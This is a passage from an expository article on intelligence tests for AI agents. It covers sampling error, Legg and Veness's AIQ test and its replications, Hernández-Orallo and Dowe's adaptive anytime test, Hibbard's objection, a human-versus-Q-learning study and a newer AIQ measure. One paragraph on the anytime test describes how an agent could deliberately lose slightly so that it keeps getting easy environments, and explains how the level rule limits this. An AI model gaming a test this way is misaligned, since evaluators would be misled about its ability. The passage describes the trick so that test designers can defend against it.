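Many more environments are needed if the useless ones produce random differences as large as the variation in the rest. A's expected total lead is then 0.2Nδ, because only a fifth of the environments contribute to it, but the lead's standard deviation is σ√N, because all of them add variation. For the expected lead to equal two standard deviations, N must be 25(2σ/δ)², or 2,500.

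In general, if a share q of the environments is useful, the tester needs 1/q times as many environments when the agents tie on the rest, and 1/q² times as many when the rest add noise. The table continues the example and shows how often a sample of 100 environments would rank A first.

| Useful share | Environments needed if the rest tie | Environments needed if the rest add noise | A first in 100 environments, rest tie | A first in 100 environments, rest add noise |
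|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 92% | 84% |
| 20% | 500 | 2,500 | 81% | 66% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 74% | 58% |

These figures are correct only if the sample contains exactly the stated share of useful environments. If the tester draws environments at random, that share varies, and both 500 and 2,500 rise by about 16. This correction grows with the gap between the agents, so the factors of 5 and 25 hold only for agents of nearly equal ability.

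Another advantage of ties is that a tester can recognize them afterwards and ignore them without changing the agents' ranking. A noisy environment looks just like a useful one after a single run, so to detect the noise, the tester has to run the same agent several times or check whether the agent's actions affect the reward.

### Giving both agents the same environments

If each agent gets its own sample, one of them may draw easier environments. Legg and Veness use a standard formula to show why sharing a sample reduces this error:

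Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if A tends to score well in the same environments as B. With separate samples the covariance is zero, so nothing offsets the two variances.

For example, suppose that differences in difficulty between environments shift both agents' scores equally, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each agent's score also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 environments per agent, the standard error of A's lead is 0.045 if the agents have separate samples and 0.014 if they share one. Separate samples would need 1,000 environments per agent to match the shared sample.

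Legg and Veness consider this technique particularly important for deciding whether a new version of an agent is an improvement, because the same environments are usually hard for both versions. The gain is smaller for agents that work very differently. If A did well mainly where B did badly, the covariance would be negative and sharing would increase the error.

Testing all agents on the same environments also means that an environment with constant rewards produces a tie, which doesn't affect the ranking. The balance condition excludes any constant reward other than zero. But neither helps with the two unmarked doors, where equally good agents can get different scores by luck.

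### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test

Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test attempted to estimate universal intelligence from a finite sample of random programs. The programs are in BF, a language with eight instructions that move a pointer left or right along a row of cells, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction, which puts a random symbol in the current cell.

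To create an environment, the tester draws symbols at random until one ends the program. Short programs turn up more often, so the sample needs no further weighting. The agent's score is the ordinary average of its results over all the sampled programs.

This avoids calculating any environment's complexity. In the C-test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, the examinee continues a series of letters. Finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for that test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The disadvantage of avoiding the calculation is that the AIQ tester has only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's complexity.

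In each interaction, the program receives all of the agent's actions so far. The first symbol it writes becomes a reward between −100 and 100, and the second becomes the observation. If the program tries to write more, it stops until the next interaction. Partly because of this rule, about 90% of programs stay within the limit on computing steps. The tester discards the others and deletes pointless code, such as an addition immediately followed by a subtraction.

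Filtering out programs that never read or never write is a much weaker condition than requiring reward sensitivity. A three-instruction program can read the agent's action, replace it with a random symbol and write that symbol as the reward. This program passes the filter, but the agent's actions don't affect the reward, so it adds noise to the ranking.

Legg and Veness run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed. This balances the test and reduces sampling error. A random agent that is lucky in one version tends to be unlucky in the other, so the two results nearly cancel. A learner can do well in both, so the efficiency gain for the other agents was typically less than a factor of 1.5.

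Stratified sampling gave a larger saving, of about four times. The tester sorts the programs into groups by length and by the patterns of instructions in them, then draws more programs from a group if the group is common or if the agent's results vary widely within it. When combining the results, the tester weights each group by how common it is, so the extra draws don't bias the score.

Suppose 80% of programs belong to a group where results have a standard deviation of 1, and 20% to a group where it is 10. Taking 71% of the draws from the second group gives the most precise estimate. Drawing in proportion to group size would require about 2.7 times as many programs for the same precision. In one of Legg and Veness's tests, the method reduced the share of sampled programs with ten or fewer symbols from almost 40% to 20%. But it responds to any variation in results, including chance, so it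 may also draw more programs with random rewards.

### What the AIQ test found

Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random. Another, Freq, ignored its observations and usually chose the action with the best average reward so far. Three were versions of Q-learning: the basic algorithm, Q(0); Q(λ), which also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward; and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate. The last, MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, built a model of its environment and planned ahead.

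With 100,000 interactions per program, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest. In shorter tests all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its rank because it learned slowly. The other agents kept their order. The most capable agent's rank therefore depended on the length of each test, and drawing more programs would not have changed that.

The order also held when Legg and Veness changed the test. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, which also changed the number of available actions. They lengthened the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the computing limit. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

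In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with newly generated programs. The table shows how much each agent's best score differed from the original, on the scale from −100 to 100, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 interactions | 10,000 interactions | 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
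| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The order of the agents stayed the same. At 100,000 interactions, the four simpler learners all scored about one point lower than before. A new sample that was slightly harder for every agent would lower their scores like this without affecting the differences between them.

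The larger differences for MC-AIXI probably come from its settings, because Vadinský didn't know which ones Legg and Veness had used. He tried 840 combinations, which averaged 47.5 at 100,000 interactions. The worst group of settings averaged 26.8 and the best averaged 51.9. He found pronounced differences between settings and smaller ones between agents. A tester who put less effort into tuning one agent than another could easily reverse their order.

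Contrary to the original results, every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions increased, and the agents' ranking changed. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-action version too closely. A ranking from this test may therefore hold for new programs but not for a different number of actions.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), a full replication of the AIQ test, concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on its settings and on the choice of reference machine. The agents' scores were also close together, which suggests that the environments may be too simple. Even so, Vadinský's *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018) recommends the AIQ test as the most suitable practical method available at the time.

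Vadinský also looked for useless environments that the original filter had missed. His slides list programs that give rewards entirely by chance, provide no observation, or overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. He proposed finding them by searching for the instruction sequences that cause each fault. In a second 2018 paper with the same main title as the replication, he used this kind of analysis to improve the test's environments.

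Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, ran a patched version of the test on two newer learning algorithms, VPG and PPO. Given enough training time, their best scores were comparable to Q-learning's, but in short tests the differences were large. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

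A larger sample can't remove the dependence on the reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that on some machines AIXI's universal intelligence is arbitrarily close to the minimum, while on others any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Veness accept that such machines exist but expect a simple, natural one to give sensible results. In support, they point out that BF was the first and only language they tried, which is encouraging but is evidence from a single language.

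### Adjusting the difficulty during the test

The AIQ test draws programs from the same distribution for every agent, so most of them may be too hard for a weak agent or too easy for a strong one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their anytime test to find each agent's level instead.

The test keeps track of a complexity level, ξ (xi), which starts at 1, and a time allowance that grows after every round. In each round, the tester picks a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent hasn't played before, with a complexity (Ktmax) between ξ − 1 and ξ. The agent plays until its time runs out, and the tester records its average reward. The level then changes according to the rule

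ξ ← ξ + ξ·reward/2

If the agent has used up all the environments at its level, the tester raises ξ by 1. The final score is the average reward across all rounds.

The changes compound, so even a slight imbalance matters. If random play averaged +0.2, a random agent's expected level would grow by 10% per round and reach about 97 after the 48 rounds of a ten-minute test.

Even in balanced environments, a high level isn't evidence of ability. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect a very fast random agent to reach high levels eventually, because it runs out of simple environments. They report the level only as extra information and don't count it in the score.

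The level changes in proportion to the reward to discourage cheating. If the level instead fell by a full step after any negative reward, an agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 in the next to get another easy one, and average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard task. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the level from 10 to 15, and returning to 10 takes a reward of −2/3, so the cheating agent averages only 1/6. It also can't do this forever, because the tester never repeats an environment.

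The same rule makes it hard to tell agents apart by their scores in a long test. Suppose an agent reaches a level where it alternates between rewards of 0.5 and −0.4. The level rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, returning to where it started, and the agent averages 0.05. A weak agent might do this at level 10 and a much stronger one at level 30, but from then on both would earn the same average reward.

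The stronger agent earns more reward while climbing to its higher level. When rewards are small, reaching level 30 instead of level 10 takes about 2.2 more in total reward. This adds 0.05 to the average reward per round in a test of 48 rounds, but only 0.005 in a test of 480. The two agents' scores therefore become more similar as the test runs longer, although an anytime test is supposed to become more accurate with time.

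The problem may not arise if, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect, very complex environments contain simpler regions with patterns that an agent can exploit. The agent's rewards could then stay positive while its level keeps rising. The two acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this for Ktmax. Item response theory avoids the problem by estimating an agent's ability from both its results and the difficulty of the tasks.

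Adaptive testing also loses the advantage of shared environments, because two agents soon reach different levels. It suits an unfamiliar agent whose ability could be anywhere from trivial to brilliant. For two agents already known to be closely matched, a fixed sample of environments at their level would probably give a more reliable ranking.

### Hibbard's objection

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's measure uses a finite number of environments and so cannot separate agents above some finite level of intelligence. This is correct for any fixed sample, because once an agent earns the highest possible reward in every environment, no better agent can score higher.

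But a sample used to rank a particular group of agents only has to work for that group. If two agents differ in universal intelligence, their expected rewards differ in at least one environment, and a finite sample that includes that environment can separate them. The objection shows that no single finite sample can separate every pair of agents. When agents reach a ceiling, a tester can add harder environments, as benchmark developers regularly do.

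The anytime test adds environments automatically, with no fixed upper limit, although the time available limits the level an agent can reach in any one test. The objection therefore applies mainly to the versions of the test with a fixed sample. Averaging rewards is a more serious problem for the adaptive version, since it may hide differences in level that appeared in the environments.

Hibbard's own proposal has no ceiling. In his game, the environment produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the agent tries to predict each one. The environment sees the predictions and may use them to avoid being predictable. With rewards of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, the game would be reward-sensitive with n = 1. It would also be balanced, because random guesses are right half the time in any such environment.

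In one version, both players are finite state machines. Level m contains every environment with at most m states. An agent passes the level if it eventually stops making mistakes against each of these environments. Its intelligence is the highest level it passes. Hibbard proves that for every level some agent passes, and that every finite-state agent fails at some level. He also records how long the agent takes to stop making mistakes, which can distinguish agents at the same level.

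This removes the ceiling but makes the test much larger. A machine with m states has a table of 2m entries, each with 2m possible values, so there are (2m)^(2m) ways to fill it in. That is 46,656 for three states and 10 billion for five, although many of these machines behave identically. A small sample can show that an agent fails a level but not that it passes. An agent that failed to learn to predict just one of the one-state machines would get a level of 0, even if it predicted all the other machines perfectly. Hibbard suggests allowing a certain share of mistakes, but the agent would still have to pass in every environment in the level.

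### People against Q-learning

The researchers behind the anytime test built prototypes in a project called anYnt, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. The prototypes used simplified environments with Good and Evil, two objects that leave positive and negative rewards behind them. Each test had a fixed length and did not adapt to the agent, so the results provide no evidence about the rule for changing ξ.

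*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with three simple agents. One moved at random. A "trivial follower" moved to Good's cell if it was next to its own, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil. An "oracle" knew where Good would go next. After 10,000 interactions in one eight-cell environment, the random agent averaged about 0, the follower 0.5, Q-learning 0.625 and the oracle 0.83.

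The order was the same over 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine. However, Q-learning overtook the follower only after a long period of learning, especially in the larger environments, so stopping the test early would have put the follower ahead. Q-learning's score also fell as environments became more complex, while the other three agents' scores barely changed. The test thus separated a learning algorithm from random play and a simple fixed strategy, although the researchers had first tried 400 combinations of settings to find the best one for Q-learning.

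Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, then tested 20 people from a university department. Each person played seven environments with three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 interactions and the largest 80. All seven added up to 350 interactions, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. The cells appeared as coloured squares, and neutral symbols stood for Good and Evil, so people had to work out which was which. Q-learning played the same 20 sets of environments.

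People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference. The experiment could therefore have missed a small human advantage, but an advantage above about 0.05 is unlikely. Both averages were well above zero, so the environments separated both from random play.

The researchers had expected a test of general intelligence to put people far ahead of Q-learning, which they don't consider very intelligent. They conclude that the results don't represent the real difference between the two. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) gives several possible reasons. Good and Evil repeated a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what the player did. The environments were small enough for Q-learning to store most of what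 it needed in a table. People also couldn't use what they learned in one environment in the next, which removed one of their usual advantages.

Sampling error does not explain the result, because the environments came from a class designed to be balanced and reward-sensitive, and people and Q-learning played the same ones. Longer tests might not have helped people, because Q-learning needs many interactions to learn well. The researchers suspected that extra time could increase Q-learning's advantage.

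They concluded that the main problem was the distribution of environments. Because it gave simple programs high probability, it produced many simple patterns and little meaningful interaction. The project then proposed a distribution, named after Darwin and Wallace, in which environments contain other agents. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues drew on this idea in their later experiment with six competing agents. Having agents compete changed what the test measures, which a larger sample of the original environments could not have done.

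### A different AIQ

AIQ now also stands for a newer measure, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object to random programs because complex tasks rarely turn up in a random sample and a score on a meaningless program doesn't indicate what an agent is good at. They propose using existing tests and measuring how complex these tests are and how much they differ from one another.

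Pereyda and Holder define a test's complexity by the agents that can solve it instead of by the length of the program that produces it. For every performance level from 0 to 1, they take the smallest policy that reaches it, then average the lengths of these policies' shortest descriptions. If a policy of 10 bits is enough for any performance up to 0.5 and one of 30 bits is needed beyond that, the complexity is 20. An environment with a complicated region that agents rarely reach would not count as complex under this definition if a short policy could do well in the rest of it. The exact value isn't practical to compute, so they use approximations.

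Each test then gets a position in a space whose dimensions represent different kinds of ability. More complex tests lie further from the centre, and dissimilar ones lie in different directions. The agent's performance on each test determines how far that test's position moves towards the centre. The agent's AIQ is the volume of the resulting shape.

An environment may separate two agents well but repeat what others have already shown. Measuring similarity addresses this problem, which the calculation with useless environments did not account for. If A's leads in m environments have a pairwise correlation of ρ (rho), these environments provide as much evidence as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten environments with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones. An ordinary average would still give all ten full weight, but in Pereyda and Holder's measure,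 a test in the same position as an existing one would not enlarge the shape.

The measure still depends on the choice of tests. Adding tests of a neglected ability could change the volumes enough to reverse a ranking. Pereyda and Holder have so far used a small set of simple tests whose structure is well understood, and leave large-scale tasks and more capable AI systems to future work.
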